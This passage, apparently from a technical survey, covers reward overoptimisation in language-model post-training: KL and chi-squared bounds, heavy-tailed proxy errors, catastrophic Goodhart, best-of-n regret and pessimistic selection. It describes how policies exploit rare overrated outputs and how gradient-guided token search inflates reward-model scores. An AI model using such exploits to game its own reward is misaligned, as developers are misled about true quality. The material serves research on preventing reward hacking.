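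K − u·gap + log E[exp(ue)] ≥ 0,

where E is the average over the reference policy's outputs. This is the entropy inequality, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The error is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ if log E[exp(ue)] ≤ u²σ²/2 for every u. Normal errors with standard deviation σ meet this condition with equality. Substituting the condition and dividing by u gives

gap ≤ K/u + uσ²/2.

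The right-hand side is smallest at u = √(2K)/σ, so

gap ≤ σ√(2K).

For σ = 1 and K = 8 nats, the gap is at most 4. Halving this bound to 2 requires cutting K to a quarter, or 2 nats. The bound covers every policy within K nats, whichever algorithm produced it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* uses the same argument for the limit on reward gains mentioned earlier.

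Subtracting the maximum gap from the proxy gain gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1. At K = 8 the tilted policy's proxy reward rises by 5.66, so the true reward must rise by at least 1.66. It actually rises by 2.83. The bound is lower because it holds for every policy within 8 nats, including those that increase the error more than the tilted policy does.

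*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the bound on the proxy gain with an exact formula. For a tilted policy, the gain is τ(K + K′), where K′ is the divergence with the two policies swapped. This follows from averaging log(π/π_ref) = r̂/τ − constant over each policy's outputs and subtracting one average from the other. The formula doesn't require sub-Gaussian rewards, but it gives only the proxy gain, which developers can measure anyway, and not how much of that gain is true reward rather than error.

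To use the bound on the gap, we need to know σ. Texts of limited length have bounded scores, so a valid σ always exists, but it can be far larger than the standard deviation of the error. Suppose the error is 100 for one in a million outputs from the reference policy and 0 for the rest. The standard deviation is 0.1, while the smallest valid σ is about 19. A policy that produces the flawed output 1% of the time has a divergence of only 0.08 nats and a gap of 1. Using the standard deviation as σ would give a limit of 0.04. Sampling would not reliably reveal the problem either, because 100,000 draws from the reference policy would miss the flawed output nine times out of ten.

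*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically choose the penalty strength τ by trial and error or adjust it during training to hit a preset divergence. They don't usually derive their KL limits from σ. The paper proposes choosing τ to maximise the reward gained per nat, after subtracting from the gain the smallest amount that would make training worthwhile. If the reward is normal with standard deviation 1 and that smallest gain is 1, the rule gives τ = 0.5 and K = 2. But the rule uses only the reward that the policy optimises, so it doesn't account for errors in that reward.

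### Quadratic proxies under a KL penalty

Quadratic rewards lie between the light-tailed and heavy-tailed cases. Let the reference policy be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and let the proxy be b·x + ½xᵀQx. The logarithm of the tilted density is then

−½xᵀ(Σ⁻¹ − Q/τ)x + b·x/τ + constant.

This describes a Gaussian only if every eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets is positive. Multiplying that matrix by Σ^(1/2) on both sides turns the condition into

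τ > largest eigenvalue of Σ^(1/2)QΣ^(1/2).

If τ is at or below that eigenvalue, the penalised objective has no optimum. The KL penalty is quadratic in the shift of the mean, so in a direction where the proxy curves upward more sharply than the penalty, moving further always increases the penalised objective. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses the penalty's quadratic form to derive the quadratic control cost common in robotics.

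With a single feature of variance 1 and a curvature of 0.1, the tilted policy's variance is 1/(1 − 0.1/τ). It is 2 at τ = 0.2 and 11 at τ = 0.11, and at τ = 0.1 no tilted policy exists. A developer who lowered τ gradually would see the variance change little for most of the way, then grow without bound as τ approached 0.1. This threshold depends on the variance of the features as well as the eigenvalues of Q. A curvature of only 0.01 along a feature with variance 100 requires τ > 1, ten times the previous threshold.

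A hard limit on K keeps the proxy gain finite, but quadratic errors still grow faster with K than linear rewards. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian feature with variance 1 by m, without changing its variance, gives K = m²/2. A linear true reward with standard deviation σ* then gains σ*√(2K), as before, while an error of ½qx² gains ½qm², or qK. For large K, each further nat therefore adds a constant amount of error but less and less true reward.

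An example with two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, shows what an optimiser does with such a proxy. The true reward is x₁ − 0.05x₂² and the proxy is x₁ + 0.25x₂², so the proxy's error is 0.3x₂².

| τ | K | Proxy gain | True gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.92 | 1.42 | 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 4.32 | 1.32 | 3 |
| 0.51 | 25 | 14.5 | −0.54 | 15 |

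No tilted policy exists at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches that value, the mean of x₁ approaches 2 and almost all further divergence comes from x₂ spreading out. The true reward therefore peaks near τ = 0.6, despite the penalty.

The bound σ√(2K) does not apply to such errors, but *Information Theoretic Guarantees* also gives a bound for *sub-gamma* tails, which are somewhat heavier than sub-Gaussian ones. This bound is σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures the extra heaviness. In the example it is 0.6√K + 0.6K, or 18 at K = 25, which is not far above the actual gap of 15. Heavier tails in the true reward can help, because optimising it directly can then gain more from the same divergence.

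### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if E[exp(ue)] is infinite for every u > 0. The entropy inequality then gives no limit, and a simple calculation shows why. If a policy outputs only reference samples whose error exceeds t, its divergence is −log P(e > t). The table gives this divergence and the average error gained per nat for three tails.

| P(e > t) | Nats for t = 10 | Nats for t = 100 | Gain per nat, t = 10 | Gain per nat, t = 100 |
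|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 1 | 53 | 5,006 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Exponential, exp(−t) | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law, t⁻³ | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2.0 | 10.7 |

When errors follow a power law, more extreme outputs give a larger average gain per nat of divergence, whereas with normal errors they give a smaller one. The policy can also produce extreme outputs only occasionally and copy the reference policy the rest of the time. If it produces them a fraction p of the time, this requires at most p times the divergence of always producing them. An average gain of 10 points then takes about 0.1 nats with t = 1,000 and 0.0002 nats with t = 1,000,000. At the higher value of t, only about one answer in 150,000 differs from what the reference policy might ordinarily have produced.

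*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any gain M and any ε above zero, some policy gains more than M in proxy reward with a KL divergence below ε. The result also holds for language models, which choose one token at a time, because the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, its gain must go to zero as the divergence does, so some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and essentially no more true reward than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the true reward doesn't have to fall.

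A KL limit can fail even when the error's tail is lighter than a power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies tails by an exponent θ, where the probability of an error above t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). Sub-Gaussian errors have θ = 2, and errors are heavy-tailed when θ is below 1. One of the paper's examples, with θ = ½, can be restated as a policy. For a fraction 1/log n of its answers, the policy draws n samples and returns the one with the largest error. Otherwise it returns a single random sample. Its KL divergence stays below 1 nat for every n, but the average error rises by 15 for n = 1 million and by 29 for n = 1 trillion.

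With heavy-tailed rewards, the rule proposed by Harris and colleagues breaks down too, because the reward per nat has no maximum. (Penalties such as χ² grow faster with large probability ratios, so they can still limit the gain in some of these cases.)

These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that under a KL penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence could both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow as well. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL limit. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy can give up some quality and use the freed divergence for more extreme errors, which raise the proxy reward more than the lost quality lowers it. But an optimiser still has to find the extreme outputs. In the example with t = 1,000,000, the reference policy produces one such output in 10¹⁸ samples, so sampling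 from it would in practice never find one, though a search guided by the reward model's gradients might.

### The independence assumption

Light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as τ goes to zero if it is unbounded and both it and the error are light-tailed. Their formal statement leaves out a further condition that they acknowledge in the discussion, namely that the error must be independent of the true reward. The reason is visible in the tilt:

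exp(r̂/τ) = exp(r*/τ) · exp(e/τ).

If the error is independent, the last factor changes the distribution of errors but not that of true rewards. The true gain is then exactly what it would be if the policy had optimised the true reward at the same τ. The error only adds to the divergence. (The tilted policy must also exist for every τ, which excludes exponential tails.)

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of the true reward. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post that preceded the paper, gives the example of people rating research plans. The true reward varies more among ambitious plans, and so does the error, because these plans are harder to judge. Dependence can help in other cases, since some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. A commenter suggests averaging many independent ratings to thin the tail of the error, but adds that human raters tend to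 make the same mistakes.

A proxy can be exploited even if it is unbiased at every level of true reward. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 if the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. As the score threshold rises, the average true reward of the outputs above it approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs near the upper edge of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. Selecting by true reward would raise the average without limit.

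Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence also explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, because the tails they measured themselves looked light.

### Tails of open reward models

They examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power-law tail from the largest values.

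The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret because they had an outlier and a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's texts, because nobody would use random tokens as a reference policy.

Sampling rarely finds extreme outputs, so the paper also searches for them with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that changes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by 0.019 points (the paper prints 0.026), with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. Such a small gain for such a large divergence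 is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart.

This evidence covers only part of what the theorems require. A sample of 16,000 provides little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy can always produce such outputs with a divergence of 9.7 nats or more. The search wasn't exhaustive, so other sequences might score much higher or be more probable.

The measurements are also of the proxy reward, not its error. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for a light-tailed proxy to have a heavy-tailed error, since extreme values of the error and the true reward would have to cancel out. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, describes a plausible way for this to happen. If a few outputs are disastrous and the proxy gives them ordinary scores, the error has a heavy upper tail because the true reward has a heavy lower one. Optimising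 the proxy wouldn't particularly favour such outputs, but a KL limit wouldn't prevent a large loss if training happened to make them more common.

For the same reason, clipping the proxy doesn't necessarily make the error light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

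### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimisation as keeping only the outputs with the highest proxy rewards. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation between proxy and true reward among those outputs falls to zero. In the strong form it becomes negative, so further selection can reduce the true reward.

An exponential error gives a simple weak case. Suppose the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent and exponential with mean 0.1. Once the threshold on the proxy score is above 1, raising it further leaves the average true reward at 0.90. This is because the exponential distribution is memoryless, so if the error is known to exceed some value, the expected excess is 0.1 whatever that value is.

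If the error instead follows a power law, exceeding x with probability (0.1/x)³ for x ≥ 0.1, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across all outputs is still 0.96.

| Lowest proxy score kept | Share of outputs kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 10% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.56 |

The true reward peaks when we keep about a tenth of the outputs, then falls back towards its starting level as we keep fewer. Errors that exceed x average 1.5x, so the average excess grows with x. Bad outputs need larger errors to reach the threshold, so they overshoot it by more on average. Among the outputs we keep, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher proxy scores.

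If the error can depend on the true reward, optimising the proxy can lower the average true reward without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but a heavier tail at worse levels. As the threshold rises, the average true reward goes to minus infinity. A developer who checked only the mean and variance of the error at each level of true reward would not detect the problem.

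*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends the analysis to dependent errors and changes the definitions. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify Goodhart's law by where the average true reward goes as the threshold rises. The law is benign if the true reward reaches its maximum even though the correlation disappears, weak if it stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The power-law example is weak by these definitions, because the average returns to 0.5 rather than 0, but strong by the older one.

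Majka and El-Mhamdi's Gaussian case, described earlier, is benign no matter how the error depends on the true reward. Let a and b be the variances of the true reward and the error, and c their covariance. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the average true reward is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 0.62m for c = 0.3 and 0.78m for c = −0.3, so Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that negative dependence helps the true reward. But a given threshold is harder to reach when c is negative, because the proxy then varies less. At equal KL divergence K, the order reverses, and the true reward increases by 0.90√(2K) for c = 0.3 and 0.74√(2K) for c = −0.3.

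In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, the true reward is exponential with mean 1, and outputs with a low true reward tend to have larger errors. Overall, the error exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(b−1), where η is now the smallest possible error and a larger b gives a lighter tail. Above a high threshold m, the average true reward is about (η/m)^(b−1), so it goes to 0, its minimum, as m grows. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that, at a fixed threshold, the average is lower when the tail is lighter, which seems to contradict the usual warning about heavy tails. But the average true reward is about equal to the share of outputs that exceed the threshold, so keeping the top 1% leaves an average of about 0.01 for every b. In this example, the damage at a given level of selection therefore comes from the dependence between the error and the true reward, and the weight of the tail hardly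 matters.

### What is unknown about newer rewards

There is little evidence about more recent reward models. Zhang and colleagues report that commonly used open models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data. To study heavy tails, they therefore had to add them artificially or attack the models by manipulating tokens. The attacks produced heavy-tailed scores, so light tails in ordinary text don't rule out heavy tails in the text that an optimiser finds.

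Tails may also differ from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a separate tail index κ for each prompt from a set of candidate answers, using proxy scores between 0 and 1. The chance that a score lies within u of the maximum is roughly u^(1/κ). For u = 0.01, that is about 40% if κ = 5, but only one in 100 million if κ = 0.25. Including too few of the top candidates makes the estimate noisy, while including too many brings in ordinary answers that don't follow the power law. Even an accurate κ only describes how often high scores occur, not whether they are correct.

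The theorists expect heavier tails in the many newer rewards that depend on what an agent does in an environment. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose proxy underestimates how easily a user becomes addicted to the content. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, and the error was heavy-tailed. The algorithm with the highest proxy score had a true reward of 986, while the highest true reward of any candidate was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang stress that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems.

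When a reward only records whether code passes its tests, the proxy is either 0 or 1, so its own tail is harmless. The error can be heavy-tailed only if some passing solutions are extremely bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of tails in real applications. For pass/fail rewards, measuring the proxy's tail would not be enough, because someone would also have to judge how much harm the worst passing solutions do.

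## Which other penalties and selection rules come with a guarantee?

A KL limit caps the exploitation gap only when very large errors are rare enough. A limit on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence needs a weaker assumption, because it works for any error with a finite variance under the reference policy. The divergence is

χ² = average over outputs y drawn from π_ref of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)².

The χ² divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If a policy always gives one answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries, the χ² divergence is 999, while the KL divergence is 6.9 nats.

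Let e be the proxy's error, shifted to average zero under the reference policy, and σ_e its standard deviation there. The gap equals the average of (π/π_ref − 1)·e over the reference policy's outputs, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

gap ≤ σ_e√χ².

In the earlier example, the error was 100 for one output in a million and 0 for the rest, so σ_e = 0.1. A policy that produces the flawed output 1% of the time has a χ² of about 100. The bound is therefore 0.1 × 10 = 1, which equals the actual gap. The KL formula with the same standard deviation gave 0.04.

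The drawback is that χ² grows very quickly. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian policy by K nats gives χ² = e^(2K) − 1, or about 8.9 million at K = 8. With normal errors and σ_e = 1, the χ² bound on the gap is 2,981, while the KL bound is 4. The χ² bound is more useful for methods that never make an output vastly more likely, such as best-of-n, where χ² is at most about (n−1)²/(2n−1), or 49 at n = 100.

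### A floor from the correlation

*Correlated Proxies* builds its guarantee on the correlation ρ between the two rewards under the reference policy. We first rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. The true reward then splits into a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder:

r* = ρr̂ + √(1−ρ²)·w,

where w also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with r̂. If the proxy gain is g, the first part contributes ρg. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of w can fall by at most √χ². Therefore

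true gain ≥ ρg − √((1−ρ²)χ²).

For ρ = 0.8, g = 2 and χ² = 5, this guarantees 1.6 − 0.6 × 2.24, or about 0.26 standard deviations of true reward.

We can improve on this. Raising the proxy by g takes a χ² of at least g², and that part of the change has no effect on the average of w, because w and r̂ are uncorrelated. Only the rest can do harm:

true gain ≥ ρg − √((1−ρ²)(χ² − g²)).

In the example, the guarantee rises to 1.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. Nobody can prove a higher guarantee from ρ, g and χ² alone, because some true reward with the right correlation gives exactly this gain.

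The theorem in *Correlated Proxies* splits the proxy instead of the true reward, which leads to

true gain ≥ (g − √((1−ρ²)χ²))/ρ,

or 0.82 in the example. This bound and the sharper one are positive under the same condition, g > √((1−ρ²)χ²). The sharper bound therefore guarantees a larger gain, but it never rescues a policy for which the paper's bound guarantees no gain at all. The polytope stopping rule described earlier uses the same condition, with the distance between visit frequencies in place of √χ².

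When an agent takes many steps, χ² has to compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. Comparing only their action probabilities can miss large differences. Suppose the reference policy leaves a safe state with probability 0.1% per step, the new policy leaves it with probability 1%, and neither can return. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.014 nats per step, but after 100 steps the chance of having left is 63% under the new policy and 10% under the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* proves that essentially no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in every environment. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

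The paper's experiments tested these penalties in four simulated environments and on a language model with a gold reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
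| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Success in the glucose simulator depended on penalising visited states instead of actions, because the proxy favours cheaper treatment and small reductions in insulin add up to dangerous blood sugar levels. The choice of divergence mattered less. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on visited states did better than either χ² version, at −10.24. On the language model, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

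These results don't test the guarantee, because the researchers picked the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Under the theorem, the strength should be √(1−ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation. For the language model, they searched down to 0.0001 times that standard deviation, a value the theorem would justify only if ρ were within five billionths of 1.

### Penalties as adversaries

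The sharper bound is the lowest true gain over all rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy. Liu and colleagues trained against this worst case in the pandemic simulator described earlier. The worst reward for a given policy has an explicit formula, which weights the proxy by ρ and subtracts a penalty for outputs that the policy has made more likely than its proxy gain can account for. If the reference policy never produces some output, the correlation doesn't restrict that output's reward, which can be arbitrarily low.

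An older result shows that ordinary penalties have the same interpretation. By the entropy inequality, for any policy π,

average of r̂ − τK = minimum over f of the average of (r̂ − f),

where the averages run over π's outputs and f can be any function for which the average of exp(f/τ) under the reference policy is at most 1. The KL penalty is therefore the most that an adversary could take from the average score by subtracting such an f.

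Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and have scores of 1 and 0. At τ = 1, the tilted policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The adversary's best choice, f = τ log(π/π_ref), lowers that answer's score by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, so both end up at 0.62. The adversary always equalises the scores at the optimum, so shifting the policy's probabilities would not increase its expected score.

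A KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, because the corresponding adversary can't choose them. A penalty of λ√χ² corresponds to an adversary who can subtract any error with mean 0 and standard deviation at most λ, including heavy-tailed ones with finite variance. Liu and colleagues note that, under certain assumptions, a 2022 worst-case formulation based on the mean and variance of the reward already covers the objective in *Correlated Proxies*.

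They report that their policies achieved the best worst-case rewards and stayed competitive on the true reward. The first finding is unsurprising because they trained the policies on that worst case. In the evaluation, they excluded trajectories that reached situations the reference policy never visits, and instead reported how common those trajectories were.

Part of the improvement came from estimating π/π_ref more accurately. Both methods estimate this ratio by training a network to distinguish situations visited by π from those visited by π_ref. The short training schedule in *Correlated Proxies* left this network inaccurate, and policies still reached situations outside the reference policy's range. Training the network for longer reduced such visits considerably. But the proven bound on the estimate's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes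 16 times as much data.

The method also needs a value for ρ. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ρ. Their search compares trained policies with one another, so it doesn't measure how well the proxy correlates with what people want.

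### How the regret of best-of-n grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a selection rule's regret, which is how much true reward it loses compared with a good policy. They assume only that the true and proxy rewards lie between 0 and R_max and that, for the given prompt, the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy is ε².

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the mean squared error over its selected outputs is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. The average error can be about 0.63ε√n. This happens when the proxy overrates one output in n by ε√n, is right about the others, and scores the overrated outputs highest, because best-of-n then selects an overrated output about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.01, such a proxy overrates 1% of outputs by 0.1 for n = 100, or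 0.01% of outputs by 1 for n = 10,000. The worst reward model is different for each n, so the regret of a single reward model need not grow like √n.

When n is small, by contrast, the samples may not include a good answer. The regret from this shrinks roughly like C/n, where C is 1 plus the χ² divergence of the comparison policy from the reference policy. If the comparison policy always gives a correct answer and the reference policy does so one time in 16, C is 16.

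Even with the best n, the guaranteed regret is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general. No algorithm can guarantee regret below ¼ε√C, which is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times ε. But if the comparison policy never makes any output much more than C times as likely, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to this lower limit.

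### Pessimistic selection

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses the policy that maximises the average proxy reward minus (λ/2)χ²:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/λ),

where the threshold c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates c from n samples. It then goes through fresh samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to (r̂ − c)/λ, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none of them, it returns one more ordinary sample.

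We can derive the guarantee for the exact policy in three steps. Let Ĉ be 1 plus this policy's own χ² divergence.

- The proxy underrates the comparison policy by at most ε√C.
- The comparison policy's lead in proxy reward is at most (λ/2)(C − Ĉ), because the chosen policy maximises the penalised score.
- The proxy overrates the chosen policy by at most ε√Ĉ, which is no more than (λ/2)Ĉ + ε²/(2λ).

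When we add these up, Ĉ cancels:

regret ≤ ε√C + λC/2 + ε²/(2λ).

The penalty thus offsets the chosen policy's own errors. At λ = ε/√C, the regret is at most 2ε√C. For ε = 0.05 and C = 16, this bound is 0.4, and no method can guarantee less than 0.05. The sampling algorithm achieves the same rate with a larger constant, and its guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n.

The earlier example with three kinds of answer shows how the rule behaves. In that example, 1% of the reference policy's outputs are exploits with a true reward of −5.

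| Penalty strength λ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.51 | 0.44 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 2.5% |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 3.9% |
| 0.26 | 1.06 | 0.65 | 5.8% |
| 0.06 | 1.18 | −0.10 | 18% |

A KL-tilted policy with the same average proxy reward of 1.04 has an average true reward of 0.11. The χ² rule does better because the ratio π/π_ref is linear in the proxy until some output's probability reaches zero, which happens here at λ = 0.51. Up to that point, a positive correlation is enough to make the true reward rise. With a weaker penalty the true reward falls, and in the limit the policy always produces the exploit. The formula ε/√C gives λ = 0.49, close to the best value.

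The χ² rule also needs fewer samples. Rejection sampling from a KL-tilted policy takes about exp(R_max/τ) samples, or about 22,000 for R_max = 1 and τ = 0.1. The χ² rule with λ = 0.1 takes about R_max/λ = 10, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with pessimistic selection on school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH), and maths and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam set. With up to 8,192 answers sampled from Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic selection had the higher average accuracy in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model. On GSM8K, the difference was clearest with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% and pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n was slightly ahead on that task.

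Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used its best penalty strength but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect that right-or-wrong tasks suit best-of-n, because on such tasks the ideal policy makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor.

### Adding noise to the scores

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to each score in best-of-n before picking the highest. Their original aim was differential privacy, which limits how much the selected answers can reveal about any one person's preference data. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution of scale s, the policy approaches the tilted policy with τ = s as n grows. The average error then levels off, whereas it can keep growing under ordinary best-of-n.

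If the proxy's error is normal under the reference policy, then for large n the regret is at most a constant times sC + ε²/s + ε√C, the same form as the pessimistic bound. The best scale s is again ε/√C, which is about 0.25 in the paper's example, where ε = 0.35 and C = 2. If one person's data can change a score by at most 0.1, noise at this scale satisfies a privacy budget of 0.8, which is fairly strict, so this privacy guarantee doesn't increase the regret bound.

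The assumption of normal errors is essential. Suppose half of all outputs have a true reward of 0.9 and half have 0. The proxy scores them correctly, except for one output in a million that scores 1 but is worth 0. Then ε = 0.001, C = 2, and the recommended scale is 0.0007. With enough samples, the noisy rule almost always returns the flawed output, while the χ² rule with λ = 0.0007 returns it 0.014% of the time. A noise scale of 0.05 would work well here, but the formula gives a much smaller one. Jain and colleagues write that their qualitative conclusions hold without normal errors, although the exact threshold does not.

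Another obstacle is that the guarantee requires the number of samples n to be at least about exp((R_max + ε)/s), which is roughly 2 billion for rewards up to 5 and a scale s of 0.25.

Their second method, PrivITP, adds normal noise to the scores and the threshold in pessimistic selection. It avoids the exponential sample requirement and separates the penalty strength from the privacy setting. However, its regret bound is proportional to √(C(ε² + R_max·s)), where s is now the scale of the normal noise. For ε = 0.05 and R_max = 1, raising s from 0 to 0.01 more than doubles the bound. Jain and colleagues report that in tests on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, best-of-n got worse with more samples but neither of their methods did. PrivITP did at least as well as the simpler rule at equal privacy.

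### Choosing which outputs to label

The rules so far take the proxy as given. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, instead ask which outputs experts should label so that developers can correct the proxy before optimising it. Their proxy is a language model that acts as a judge. If q is the distribution from which they draw outputs for labelling, the loss in the KL-penalised true objective is at most

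(1/(2τ)) × coverage factor × variance of the corrected judge's remaining error under q.

The optimised policy depends on the unknown true reward, so the envelope of an output is defined as the highest probability it has under any policy that some plausible reward could produce. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, over all outputs, of an output's envelope to its probability of being labelled. Envelope sampling draws outputs for labelling in proportion to their envelopes.

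Suppose one plausible policy gives answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, and another does the reverse. The envelope is 0.9 for both answers, so the rule samples them equally often, with a coverage factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Labelling only outputs from the first policy would give a factor of 9. No sampling distribution has a smaller factor than the rule's. If a distribution has factor F, each output's envelope is at most F times its sampling probability. The sampling probabilities sum to 1, so F is at least the sum of the envelopes, which is 1.8 here.

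To make this practical, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected judge each differ from the current judge by a function whose standard deviation is at most M and whose range is at most S on outputs of the policy optimised against the current judge. Envelope sampling then gives more weight to that policy's rare outputs. With τ = 1, M = 0.3 and S = 3, an output with probability 0.001 gets about 20 times its original weight before normalisation, and one with probability 0.5 gets 1.3 times.

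For long texts, however, nearly every output is extremely improbable, so the weights are almost equal unless S/τ is very large. With almost equal weights, the method amounts to labelling the outputs of the judge-optimised policy.

Their theoretical example has one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates, and each label corrects the judge's score only for its own output. Suppose K = 1,000 and the base model produces a bad output once in a thousand tries. About 20,000 envelope samples are enough to correct the scores of all the bad outputs with 95% confidence. With 1.8 million samples from the base model, many bad outputs would probably remain overrated, and strong optimisation would find them. A real judge can generalise from its corrections, so the practical difference may be much smaller. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples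 reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with base-model samples did not.

### What has to be known in advance

| Rule | Needed in advance | Can ratings supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty or worst-case reward | Correlation ρ | Yes, except for the effect of rare errors |
| Pessimistic selection | Error size ε and coverage C for each prompt | ε with the same exception; C only roughly |
| Noisy best-of-n | ε, C, the maximum reward and normal errors | Partly, since ratings can't establish normality in the tails |
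| Envelope sampling | Limits M and S on the judge's error | M partly; S no |

The correlation ρ is the easiest of these to estimate. If ρ is 0.8 and the rewards are roughly normal, 1,000 rated outputs give a standard error of about 0.01. Random noise in the ratings lowers the measured correlation, which makes the guarantee more cautious. If half the variance of the ratings is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.57.

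Pessimistic selection requires an error size for each prompt, so people would have to rate many answers to the same question. The coverage C is harder to estimate because it depends on a good policy that nobody has found yet. For right-or-wrong questions, though, it is about 1 divided by the reference policy's accuracy. The range S in envelope sampling depends on the judge's most extreme errors, and Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that their assumption typically can't be verified.

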